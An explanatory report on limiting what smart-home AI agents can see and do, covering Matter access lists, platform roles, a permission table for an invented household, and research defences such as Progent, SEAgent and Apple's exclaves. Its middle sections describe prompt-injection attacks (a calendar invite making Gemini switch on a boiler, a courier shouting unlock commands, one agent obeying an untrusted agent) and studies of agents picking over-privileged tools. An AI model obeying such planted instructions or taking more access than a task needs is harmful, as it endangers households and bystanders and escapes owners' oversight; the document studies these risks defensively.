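Every Matter device keeps an access control list, which Nordic Semiconductor's *Access Control Guide* describes. Each entry names a privilege level, who holds it and which parts of the device it covers. A part can be as small as a single "cluster", a group of related functions such as on/off. The four levels in use are View, Operate, Manage and Administer, and each includes those below it. Pigweed's *ACL Cluster* defines Administer as including the power to change the access list itself. An agent should never hold this level, because it could then rewrite its own limits.

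Matter has covered cameras since version 1.5, released in November 2025. Setting up a video stream involves its own clusters (Espressif, 2026), so an access list could in principle allow a doorbell's alerts but not its video. But the list's entries have no field for hours, purpose or expiry. They also identify controllers, such as a hub or an app, rather than people, so the list can't distinguish a parent from the nanny when both speak to the same hub. Device makers need to support only three entries for each network a device joins, which even a modest household could use up.

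The list doesn't govern everything the camera produces, either. The device maker or platform decides how clips are stored and played back, according to MacRumors' *Matter 1.5 Launches With Camera Support* (2025). An agent denied access to the live stream might still find a recording of the same scene in the maker's cloud.

Matter 1.6 also makes it easier to share too much. Its Joint Fabric feature lets several companies' controllers manage one network, and all of them can access any device added to it, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. This saves a household with both Apple and Google devices a lot of setup, but an owner who adds a nursery camera for one app should check which other apps can access it.

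Google Home assigns people roles, and Google recommends Admin for partners and Member for people who should have limited access. When the roles arrived, 9to5Google (2024) reported that Members can watch cameras live by default but need an extra "Activity" permission to see the history. This is almost the reverse of "events but not video". A nanny with a default Member account could look into the kitchen on a Saturday but couldn't check whether a parcel had come on Tuesday. Outside developers can face tighter limits than members of the household, because Google checks that the user has agreed to share each "trait", or function, of a Nest device with them.

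Apple's *Share control of your home* describes two roles, Resident and Guest. Residents can use every accessory at any time. Guests can use only chosen doors, locks and other security accessories, only while they are at the house, and only on a set schedule. The owner can also set camera viewing separately for each person. A Guest role suits the nanny's door code well, but it doesn't limit what the parents or an agent can see of her.

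Home Assistant comes closest to a permission list meant for an agent. It splits each device into "entities", such as a doorbell's button and its camera, and the owner chooses which entities the voice assistant can access.

| Platform | Who gets the access | Doorbell events but not video | Only when the nanny is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartThings app permissions | An outside app | No, reading covers the whole device | No |
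| Matter access list | A controller | In principle, by leaving out the video clusters | No |
| Google Home roles | A person | No, the default is closer to the reverse | No |
| Google's Nest access for developers | An outside app | Probably, by granting some traits only | No |
| Apple Home roles | A person | Partly, through each person's camera setting | No, the schedule limits guests only |
| Home Assistant's list | The assistant, whoever is speaking | Yes, if the doorbell has separate entities | Only with an automation that switches the camera off |

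The last column is discouraging, partly because of the rule itself. To follow it, the system has to know when the nanny is in the house, and the obvious way to find out is to track her. Her working hours are a better condition, since she and the household already know them and the system needs no sensor to apply them. They don't cover her when she stays late, so the household should add a margin and keep the camera off whenever it is unclear whether she is there.

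### The household's permissions

The table applies the seven parts to the invented household. "Shift" means the nanny's working hours.

| Requester | Device and room | Data or action | Answer | Hours, purpose and expiry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Doorbell, porch | "Adult", "child" and "package" labels | Yes | Any time, for delivery and return alerts; one year | Labels are enough for both tasks |
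| Agent | Doorbell, porch | Video, pictures, written descriptions | No | | They add faces and clothing that the tasks don't need |
| Anyone | Doorbell, neighbour's path | Everything | No | Permanent mask over that part of the view | No task in this house needs it |
| Parents | Doorbell, porch | Live video | Yes | After a ring, to decide whether to answer; ends with the visit | A label doesn't show who is there |
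| Nanny | Doorbell, porch | Live video | Yes | After a ring during her shift; until her contract ends | She is alone with the child when couriers come |
| Agent, for parents | Doorbell and lock | "The child and nanny are back" | Yes | During the shift, same day only; until her contract ends | It answers the safety question and leaves no history |
| Agent, for parents | Doorbell and lock | List of the nanny's arrival times | No | Unless she agrees and can read the list | The safety alert doesn't need it |
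| Agent, for anyone present | Display, kitchen | Words spoken after the wake word | Yes | To answer that request; ends with the answer | Timers and songs need nothing more |
| Agent, for parents | Display, kitchen | One still picture | Yes | House empty and at least an hour outside the shift, to check the hob; ends after one picture | It catches a real danger with nobody in view |
| Anyone | Display, kitchen | Remote viewing, continuous listening | No | | Both would cover most of the nanny's working day |
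| Agent | Vacuum, ground floor | Start, stop, "stuck" alert | Yes | Daily at eleven, to clean; one year | Cleaning needs no pictures outside the vacuum |
| Anyone | Vacuum, ground floor | Live camera | No | | The vacuum can steer without showing anyone the view |
| Agent | Lock, front door | Lock the door, check that it is locked | Yes | Any time, for security; one year | A mistake is a nuisance, and the adults and nanny have codes |
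| Agent | Lock, front door | Unlock the door, change codes | No | | One mistake could let in a stranger |
| Nanny | Lock, front door | Her own code | Yes | Shift plus 30 minutes each side; until her contract ends | Buses run early and late |
| Anyone | Lock, front door | Delete log entries by hand | No | | Otherwise one person could hide a visit |
| Agent | Thermostat, hall | Latest motion reading | Yes | To set the heating; each reading replaces the last | A history would reveal the family's routine |
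| Nanny | Thermostat, hall | Change the temperature | Yes | While she is in the house; until her contract ends | She works there nine hours a day |
| Child | Display, kitchen | Songs and stories | Yes | With an adult in the room; review when she starts school | She can't yet judge purchases or settings |

The agent can send the safe-return alert using only derived signals. When the doorbell labels an adult and a child and the nanny's code opens the lock just afterward, the agent infers that the two are home without seeing either of them. It will sometimes be wrong, for example when the nanny arrives with somebody else's child. A worried parent can phone her.

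Couriers and the neighbour have no access, so they never appear as requesters. Refusing them access does not protect them, and only the mask over the path reduces what the doorbell records of the neighbour.

None of the platforms above could enforce the whole table. For example, Matter's list can grant access to the lock's cluster but not to a single command inside it, so it can't allow locking without also allowing unlocking. The household would need a separate program between the agent and the lock to refuse the unlock command. The same program could narrow permissions further during a task.

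### When the people in charge disagree

The table treats "parents" as a single requester, but couples don't always agree. Participants in the survey by He and colleagues often justified full access for a spouse by saying that partners should be equal, and several worried that a wrongful refusal would look like distrust. Equal access doesn't resolve the disagreement when one parent wants the kitchen camera on and the other wants it off. Zeng and Roesner point out in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019) that smart home systems affect everyone living in the home, while some products lack even basic access control.

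Observing is hard to undo, so a sensible rule is that both adults must agree to add access and either can remove it. This could endanger a child if one parent relies on a camera to watch for the child's seizures and the other turns it off in an argument, so medical uses might need both adults to agree to removal too. The rule also assumes that each adult is free to refuse, so the second approval means very little where one partner controls the other.

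The rule doesn't work for actions such as setting the heating, because the heating has to be at some temperature. Matter 1.6 partly solves this by letting an agent or app send the thermostat a time-limited suggestion instead of a command. If somebody has just turned the dial by hand, the thermostat can decline and send back a standard explanation, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance. This lets people overrule software, but two people who disagree about the temperature still have to settle it between themselves.

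Parent-child settings in products mostly govern what the child may control. Android Authority reported that children under 13 can use their Google accounts to turn on lights, play music and unlock doors, with history and settings off by default. People in the survey were stricter. On average across capabilities, 69.4% would never give an 8-year-old access. They were significantly more permissive with a 16-year-old for 12 of the 17 capabilities that applied to both ages.

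For the four-year-old in the invented household, how long her parents may watch her matters more. An alert that she is back from the park is reasonable when she is four but would be intrusive at fifteen. He and colleagues list a parent tracking a teenager among the threats a home system should consider. Permissions to observe a child should therefore expire at set ages, and an older child should have a say in whether to renew them. The parents' authority over their daughter doesn't extend to the nanny, although a camera pointed at either of them will usually show both.

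### Settings that nobody maintains

The household table has 19 rows for five devices, and hardly any family would write it, let alone update it. The survey's 22 capabilities and six relationships make 132 decisions, even without accounting for the time of day. Most Ring customers left two-factor authentication off, even though it was a single setting.

Simple defaults are therefore likely to protect more people than elaborate controls. He and colleagues propose a short questionnaire at setup, starting from rules that most participants shared: anyone at home can adjust the lights, young children need supervision, only a spouse gets administrative access and nobody can delete logs. *Hestia* (Goutam, Enck and Reaves, 2018) presents a system that generates least-privilege rules for the home network automatically, so users have nothing to decide. It separates controllers, such as hubs, from devices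 like bulbs and sensors, and isolates devices from one another without breaking their functions. It would not restrain an agent that runs on a controller, though, because the network has to allow the agent's connection to the camera.

Defaults also fail people whose situation is slightly unusual. One of the survey's suggested rules is that visitors, including babysitters, should never use locks, doors or cameras. Under this rule, the nanny couldn't let herself in or see who was ringing. Wrong refusals can also lead owners to grant too much access. An owner who gets a call from a nanny stuck outside may well make her an administrator and never change it back.

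As a workable compromise, the manufacturer can ship a few preset roles, with raw feeds off for agents, and the owner can write only the exceptions. In this household those are mainly the nanny's door code, her view of the doorbell camera and the safe-return alert. Each exception should expire automatically, so that a forgotten one doesn't stay open for years. Camera access can lapse without notice, but the lock should warn both the parents and the nanny a week before her code expires, since otherwise she may be locked out in the cold with a four-year-old.

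## Limiting access while the agent works

The household's permission table lists everything the agent may ever do, and no single task needs all of those permissions. If the agent holds its doorbell, lock and kitchen permissions while it is only setting the heating, and it makes a mistake or someone tricks it during that task, the result can affect all of those devices.

Phone apps have this problem in a milder form, because a developer writes an app for a fixed set of jobs and can list the permissions it needs at installation. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no such fixed purpose. Its needs become clear only when somebody gives it a task, and they can change with the next request. In their example, an agent that has to comment on one issue in a software project needs write access to a single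 comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs read access instead. Wiping the agent's memory between the two tasks would be secure, but it would also erase anything useful the agent had learned.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every project its user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one project requires only two tools, both read-only. A narrower token would be enough until the user asked for a code repair, which needs write access. Run-time systems therefore start each task with little access, check every tool call, and take the access back afterwards.

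### What agents choose when several tools would do

These limits would be unnecessary if agents reliably picked the least powerful tool that worked. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all complete the task, three of which had more access than the task needed. The researchers also made the lower-access tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. They counted a violation when the agent used a high-access tool before trying every lower-access one.

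Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most of GPT-5.2's violations came after a lower-access tool failed. It started with a high-access tool in five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-access tool and in 35 after trying two.

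None of the scenarios was set in a home, so the percentages may not apply there. The effect of failures probably does, because home devices often lose their connections. An agent whose request for doorbell labels times out may well try the doorbell video next. The poor results of small models are also a problem for a household that wants to run a model on its own hardware to keep recordings at home.

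Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The notes reduced violations by up to 19.3 percentage points, while similar notes about response times did not. On most models, though, they mainly delayed the switch to high-access tools until the agent had tried all the lower-access ones. Combining the notes with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, and in the best case raised the share of scenarios completed without any high-access tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, nearly half ended with a high-access tool or an unfinished task. The notes add almost no overhead and are worth including, but something outside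 the model still has to be able to refuse access.

### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection is text or speech from an outsider that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the owner's request and the contents of an email or web page as the same kind of input, and nothing reliably marks which has authority. The agent then becomes a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

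An agent can't ignore every instruction it comes across during a task because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, it has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. They distinguish harmful instructions from useful ones by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. The source is hard to establish at home, because anyone within earshot can supply input through a microphone and a camera can pick up whatever is printed on a parcel.

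In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair got Google's Gemini to operate devices in a flat by placing instructions in a calendar invitation. Gemini turned off lights, opened shutters and switched on a boiler, although the user had only asked about the calendar. The researchers warned Google before publishing, and Google sped up its rollout of defences, including software that detects suspicious instructions and more requests for the user's confirmation before Gemini acts. Both changes help, but the software can miss an attack and confirmation depends on the user's attention. Limiting access by task would have been a stronger defence, since reading a calendar does not require control of a boiler.

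Recent models resist these attacks much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside firm Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with an automated safety check, and the average success rate without the check was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automated review and 19.03% without it. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and the tasks involved browsers and software tools rather than homes. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 1 in 240. That rate may be acceptable for summarising web pages, but it is too high for an agent that can unlock a front door, because any passer-by can shout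 instructions to it.

### Five levels of narrowing

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on authorising agents and sets out five levels at which least privilege must apply. Suppose a parent asks the household's agent whether a parcel has arrived.

The broadest way to limit access is to choose which tools the agent has. To answer a question that requires only the doorbell, the agent should have access to the doorbell and not the lock. Many systems have no finer limit than this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization (2026)* audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let a developer choose the agent's tools but by default don't check whether each call is authorized.

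The next level is to check whether the current step needs the tool the agent has chosen. The agent may need to read the doorbell at the start of the task, but not again once it has its answer.

The arguments of a tool call are its details, such as which door to lock or whom to notify. They should be checked separately because a harmless tool can do damage with the wrong arguments. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a smart-home scenario protected by CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls using only the owner's request. The owner wanted the agent to read a message and then give their daughter access to the front door. The agent made exactly the planned calls, but text planted in the message replaced the daughter's identity with a stranger's in the second call, so the stranger got access.

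Another limit restricts the data a tool returns. For example, a doorbell tool can return a label instead of a picture of the courier's face. This is probably the most important of the five limits for bystanders, because it protects them even when the agent makes no mistakes and nobody attacks it.

Finally, an agent may hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which should get no more authority than its part requires. *Authority Is Not a String (2026)* describes a way to do this for coding agents. The system sets a limit on authority for the whole task before any project text or tool output is available, so text that the agent reads later can't raise the limit. Sub-agents can receive authority only within that limit.

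Checking each call separately doesn't stop an agent from combining the results of several permitted calls to learn something that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with database queries. For example, a month of the readings behind the household's safe-return alert would show the nanny's hours. The limit therefore has to cover what the agent may infer as well as what it may read.

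### Four systems that narrow access

MiniScope calculates how much access to grant an agent. Many online services divide access into OAuth scopes, which are named bundles of permissions, and some scopes contain others. MiniScope arranges the scopes into a hierarchy, then chooses which to grant by solving an integer program that finds the combination with the lowest total weight that still lets the agent do the task.

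But "lowest cost" depends on the costs someone has assigned. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization (2026)* notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one best answer. In a home there is often more than one. An agent could check whether anyone is in by reading either the hall motion sensor or the lock's log. Neither permission includes the other, and members of a household might reasonably disagree about which is more intrusive. MiniScope can also choose only among the scopes a service offers, so it could not separate locking from unlocking on a platform that bundles them. Its method fits online accounts better than the locks and cameras in this household.

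*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments. In one example, an agent has to carry out a to-do list in an email. A language model drafts the first rules from the user's request, so at first the agent can only search for that one email. When the list turns out to require a summary posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, the model proposes wider rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions with certainty, then compares the old rules with the new ones. The new rules take effect at once if they only remove access, but somebody has to approve them if they add any. Fooling the model that writes the rules therefore isn't enough for an attacker to give the agent new access.

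Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, neither of which tests home devices. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, but only 1.0% did when Progent was running. The equivalent figures for ASB were 70.3% and 3.9%. On AgentDojo, 6% of rule updates needed approval.

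SEAgent, the framework from Ji and colleagues, instead tracks how information moves. It labels every tool by what it acts on (local, external or physical), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent graphs which person, tool or agent passed information to which, and checks the graph for forbidden paths. For example, one rule blocks any path from unfiltered external content to a sensitive tool that writes or executes.

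No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, which has 80 tools. One group of InjecAgent attacks would cause physical harm, for example by giving a stranger access through a simulated smart lock. These attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent 21.76% of the time when delivered through a tool's output and 80% of the time when delivered through a poisoned database. In a separate test of 214 ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two. These results depend on correct labels, which the researchers produced with a language model and checked by hand.

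Ji and colleagues also described a case study in which one agent misused another. A web-search agent from an untrusted source asked the household's lock agent to open the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the lock agent obeyed it. When SEAgent was running, it blocked the request because the path led from an unverified agent to a highly sensitive tool.

SEAgent's label for physical tools is of limited use because none of the four rules in the tests refers to it. The rule against planted instructions covers only content from *external* tools. A doorbell microphone might well be labeled physical instead, and then the rule would not apply to anything a courier shouted. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, so a household would need to write a rule for every camera. Progent blocks any action its rules don't mention.

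*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSandbox, a conceptual framework that limits what the agent knows. A persistent agent holds the user's profile and never deals with outsiders. For each task it creates a temporary agent, and a component called the data minimiser decides which facts that agent receives. When the task ends, the system discards the temporary agent along with any planted instructions it picked up. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 4.34% of the time on average, compared with 44.35% without a defence. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 58.84%, but that is the average share of tasks the unprotected agent completed under attack.) When nobody attacked it, the agent completed 82% of tasks with AgentSandbox and 83.81% without protection.

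The data minimiser comes closest to what bystanders need, though Zhang and colleagues did not test any home devices. The temporary agent would get today's doorbell labels to answer the parcel question, and it would never learn the nanny's hours or the family's holiday dates.

| System | When no rule settles the matter | Attack success without and with it | Home devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Blocks the call | AgentDojo: 39.9%, 1.0%; ASB: 70.3%, 3.9% | Not in these benchmarks |
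| SEAgent | Allows the call | AgentDojo: 39.1%, 0%; InjecAgent: 7% to 80% by type, 0% | Simulated devices in InjecAgent, including a smart lock; one case study of a lock |
| AgentSandbox | Withholds doubtful data or asks the user | AgentDojo: 44.4%, 4.3% | None |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the underlying models and test set-ups differed. AgentSandbox's main test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and fewer attacks would probably succeed against an unprotected current model than against an unprotected GPT-4o.

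### What should replace constant prompts

Somebody has to approve wider access in Progent, most obviously the owner. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa doubt that owner approval works, partly because users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic reported that figure in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026, and by August put it at 97%.

Most of the requests were probably fine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was testing its own product, and the testers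 had no projects of their own at risk, so real owners may be somewhat more careful. But neither fact easily explains why refusals fell over a session.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably bad rather than dangerous. Still, a household is more likely to think about a plan to "check for parcels today using the doorbell labels" than about an agent's fifteenth request to read a sensor.

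An automated check can make some of the decisions, although it also makes mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that its check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A home system shouldn't copy the design directly, because the check skips tools that only read files, on the reasoning that reading changes nothing. When a nanny is in the kitchen, reading the camera there harms the nanny even if the agent does nothing else.

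The elastic proposal from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa replaces most prompts with a budget. The agent has a small permanent baseline and borrows anything more on a short lease, within limits the owner sets. Borrowed access costs points for every minute the agent holds it:

cost per minute = total power held × 1 / (1 − *p*)

Permission to read has a power of 1, permission to write 3, and permission to administer 9. An agent uses points each minute equal to the total power of its permissions times a multiplier, which rises with the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The main forbidden combination combines untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that sends information out or changes something. For example, an agent that has read public comments, which are untrusted input, uses 1.5 points a minute to read a public project's code. Adding permission to write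 there raises the total power to 4 and the multiplier to 3, so the agent uses 12 points a minute. The system refuses any permission that would complete the combination, however many points the agent has. Frequent requests use extra points, and an agent that runs out loses all the permissions it has borrowed.

The owner sees only requests that are within the limits but exceed the budget, grouped into one batch. In a simulated attack, a hijacked agent tried to collect private projects one by one, and the owner received a single request for 22 of them when the task was only a simple summary. A request like that is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet tested the approach with real owners or home devices.

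Two of the proposal's features would suit a home well. Access ends automatically, and the system treats an agent that has seen sensitive data as still holding it until its working memory is gone. But a stranger's voice and the power to unlock a door are only two of the three parts of the forbidden combination, so that pairing would use up much of the budget without being banned. The proposal also allows outright bans on single operations, and a household should use one for unlocking.

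Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the check to the risk, with narrow access and a log for low-risk reads and a person's approval for actions such as payments and deletions. This is a sensible basis for the home if cameras are not treated as low-risk. The agent would do routine things, such as reading a doorbell label, without asking. The system would automatically refuse anything the household has banned, because a tired parent might approve it if asked. The agent would request approval only for unusual tasks, and the request should state the whole task, the people it would observe and when the access ends. If somebody else is in the room, the request should go to more people than the owner, since the parent approving it may be at the office while the nanny is on camera.

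### A courier at the door

It is 11:20 on a Tuesday, and the nanny is in the kitchen with the child. A courier walks up with a parcel.

1. The doorbell sends the labels "adult" and "package". Ordinary software, rather than the model, opens a delivery task with a fixed ceiling: for ten minutes the agent may read the doorbell's labels, check whether a parcel is due and send one notice. The software sets this ceiling before the agent has received a word from the porch, so the courier can't talk it into more.
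2. The agent asks the parents' delivery app what is due, a permission the parents would have to add to their table. The app returns a carrier and a time, "between 11 and 1", without the contents or earlier orders. The agent concludes that this is probably the expected parcel. It has identified the delivery, and it doesn't need to identify the courier.
3. The agent asks for the labels again to check that the parcel is still there, and the request times out. The kitchen display can see the front door down the hall, so the agent proposes taking a picture with it. The program that checks tool calls refuses, because the household allows such a picture only when the house is empty and well outside the nanny's hours. The agent tries the doorbell again, and this time it answers.
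4. The courier is in a hurry. He uses the display's wake word and shouts through the letterbox for it to unlock the door. A good model would probably ignore him. Suppose this one doesn't, and proposes the command "unlock, front door". The checking program treats an unrecognised voice as a guest, finds no unlocking in the delivery task, and finds that the household bans the agent from unlocking at all. The lock receives nothing.
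5. The agent sends its notice: "Parcel at the door, probably the one due today." The nanny looks at the doorbell's live view, which she may use during her shift, and decides whether to open the door.
6. The courier leaves and the task closes, which ends the agent's access to the delivery app. The refused commands go into the audit log.

The courier gained nothing by fooling the model in step 4, provided that the checking program is the only route to the lock. If the agent also has a login for the lock maker's cloud service, it can bypass the program. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the device is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task and may lack the reason for a command. They recommend several layers, and a household with a lock should have at least two. For instance, the lock itself could reject all remote unlock commands,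 so that a mistake in the program doesn't open the door.

Under the ban, the agent would also refuse the nanny if she were outside with the child and shouted for the door to open. This drawback is tolerable because she has her own code.

These checks also can't verify that a permitted message is true. If the man on the porch says he has come about a gas leak and the agent repeats this in its notice, the nanny may open the door. The system should therefore build the notice from the doorbell's labels and the delivery app, and leave out anything the visitor said. He can still tell her through the door that there is a gas leak, but then she knows the claim comes from him.

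## Keeping raw audio and video away from the agent

In the courier example, a checking program blocked the agent from getting a picture from the kitchen display, but the display's camera was still running. A flaw in that program, or another app with access to the same camera, could still have released the picture. A safer design removes the raw feed before it reaches the agent, so later mistakes expose less.

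Sound and images pass from the sensor to the device's chip, then to its operating system, and often on to the agent and the company's servers. Engineers can cut the feed at any of these points. Cutting it earlier protects people from more of those who could watch or listen, but it also disables more of the features the owner paid for.

### Where the feed can stop

A shutter over the lens keeps the picture from all software, including software that an intruder controls, and the nanny can see from across the kitchen that it is closed. It doesn't block sound, so the microphone needs its own switch that cuts the power or the signal. Some switches only signal the software to stop, and the software can ignore them. A reader commenting on *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (Schneier, 2026) described a laptop whose Wi-Fi slide switch seemed reliable until the reader installed a different operating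 system, which could turn the Wi-Fi on regardless of the switch's position. Another reader's laptop has physical switches for both the camera and the microphone.

Wake-word detection works only for sound. A small program listens for a phrase such as "Hey Siri", and the agent gets no audio until the program finds a match. After a match, the agent may receive speech from everyone in the room, including people who didn't say the phrase. The same can happen during a misactivation, when the device starts recording or transmitting although nobody meant to address it.

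With on-device processing, the device recognises people or objects itself and sends no recordings to the company. DJI's planned Local Data Mode for its vacuums takes this approach. But the operating system still handles the raw feed, so an intruder who takes over the device can watch it. Isolated processing prevents this by running the recognition software in a part of the chip that the operating system can't read.

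Giving the agent only derived signals limits the output and can be combined with any of the other measures. Some other part of the system still receives the picture, at least briefly, and a household that buys a "labels only" product should find out which part does.

Encrypting the traffic to a server did not contain the DJI flaw, and a server normally has to decrypt a recording before it can run a model on it. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute servers to handle a request without keeping the data or letting Apple's staff see it. Siri Recap, a feature on the newest Apple Watch, uses these servers to summarise nearby conversations once the wearer turns it on, even though the other people talking haven't opted in. According to 36Kr's *苹果把摄像头做成"不录像的传感器*, the audio goes to the wearer's iPhone and to Private Cloud Compute, and the wearer gets a written summary but no recording.

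The table treats each measure on its own and assumes that it works as designed.

| Measure | What the agent gets | What the operating system gets | What the company gets | What an intruder can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter or true hardware switch | Nothing from that sensor | Nothing from that sensor | Nothing from that sensor | Nothing, without touching the device |
| Wake-word detection | Sound after the wake word | All sound, unless the detector is isolated | Sound after the wake word, if servers process it | All sound, after taking over the operating system |
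| On-device processing | Whatever the operating system passes on | The raw feed | No recordings | The raw feed, after taking over the device |
| Isolated processing | Small signals | Small signals | At most the same signals | Small signals, unless the intruder also breaks the isolation |
| Derived signals only | Labels or text | Depends on where the processing happens | Depends on where the processing happens | Labels or text from the agent; possibly the raw feed elsewhere |
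| Protected cloud processing | The result | The raw feed, before it goes to the server | No readable recordings | The raw feed from the device, but not from the server |

The right choice depends on the device. The household's vacuum needs its camera to steer, so a shutter is impractical and on-device processing is the sensible minimum. The doorbell has to watch the porch all day, so it depends on the mask and the labels-only rule already in the household's permission table. The kitchen display can run timers and play songs without a camera, so its shutter can stay closed for the nanny's whole shift. This protects her from the camera better than any software from Apple or Google could, but it doesn't block sound.

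### How Apple's Secure Exclaves work

Apple published "Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing" on 12 November, the day before HomeView went on sale. MacRumors' *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (2026) notes that the design also protects the iPhone 18 Pro and other products. Tsai's *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (2026) quotes Apple's central requirement that ambient sensing "must never record audio or video" or expose either to the rest of the operating system.

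An exclave is a sealed compartment on Apple's chip where software can process camera and microphone data. Exclaves run on their own small operating system. A component called the Secure Page Table Monitor controls which software can read which parts of the memory, and it has more authority than the kernel, the core of the main operating system. Once the monitor assigns memory to the exclaves, the kernel cannot read or reassign it. An intruder who takes over the main operating system therefore shouldn't be able to reach the raw feed.

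The exclaves still share the main system's processor, and the kernel gives them time on it. A compromised kernel could presumably withhold that time and stop person recognition, but this would not reveal any pictures. The exclaves also share the Neural Engine, the part of the chip that runs AI models. According to Mac OTAKARA's *常時マイク・カメラオンの時代に、Appleはいかにして「プライバシーの矛盾」を破綻させずに解決したのか？*, Apple gave the exclaves their own queue for the engine, and the engine's local storage is erased when it switches from the ordinary queue to the isolated one.

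Apple fixes in advance which messages software can exchange with an exclave, down to the type of each value, because isolation would achieve little if software could request anything from it. When the device starts, one program hands out the communication channels and then deletes itself, after which nothing on the device has permission to create a new one. In *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*, Pogorelec (2026) adds that Apple audits each connection to the main system so that only the metadata needed for ambient sensing gets out.

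HomeView recognises up to six enrolled people in this way:

1. At startup, the person-recognition exclave loads the enrolled people's face and voice models and an identity database from protected storage.
2. The camera exclave receives each frame, looks for faces and crops them. It notifies the main operating system that somebody may be there but does not send the image.
3. Meanwhile, the audio exclaves remove echoes from the microphone's signal and pass the sound to the recognition exclave. The main system gets only a notification.
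4. The recognition exclave has the Neural Engine turn the face and voice into numerical templates, and the software compares these with the database.
5. The main operating system receives a person's ID, their position and a confidence score. The exclaves discard the images and sound.

"Hey Siri" on the iPhone 18 Pro works similarly. A low-power processor listens for a sound that might be the phrase, then a more accurate model inside an exclave checks it. If the model confirms the phrase, the main system receives a signal to start Siri, but not the audio captured so far.

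This describes what Apple calls ambient mode. During a video call or a conversation with the assistant, the device is in active mode, and the full feed can go to the main operating system. Exclaves don't limit what an agent does with the feed after that, so the household still needs its permission table. The design also covers only the device's own camera and microphone. HomeView can show pictures from nine other cameras, and those pictures have already left the devices that took them before they appear on screen.

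### Faces that match nobody

If the household's kitchen display is a HomeView and the parents have enrolled only themselves, the camera exclave still finds and crops the nanny's face when she walks in. The recognition exclave must then compute a template of her face and compare it with the stored ones to determine that she isn't enrolled.

Apple's promise to discard raw images applies to the nanny as well, and the main system doesn't get her picture, only a notification that somebody may be present. It is unclear from Mac OTAKARA's description how soon her temporary template is deleted, or whether the main system receives a result such as "unknown person". In a house where only three adults regularly spend time, "unknown person, kitchen, 10:15 on a Tuesday" would be enough to identify her.

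The parents could also enrol the nanny, since HomeView has room for six. She would get her own music and reminders, but the main system would receive her ID and position whenever the display recognised her. If it kept those signals, the parents would have a timed record of her movements around the kitchen, even though the exclaves had deleted every image. She is probably better off not being enrolled, unless she wants the features herself and knows what the display reports about her.

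### What the indicator light does and doesn't show

The traditional protection against secret filming is a light on the same power supply as the camera, so that one can't be on without the other. This doesn't suit ambient sensing, because the light would always be on and nobody could tell background sensing from active recording (Qureshi, 2026, *How Apple’s HomeView Keeps Your Camera and Mic Data Private*). Apple therefore uses the light only for active mode.

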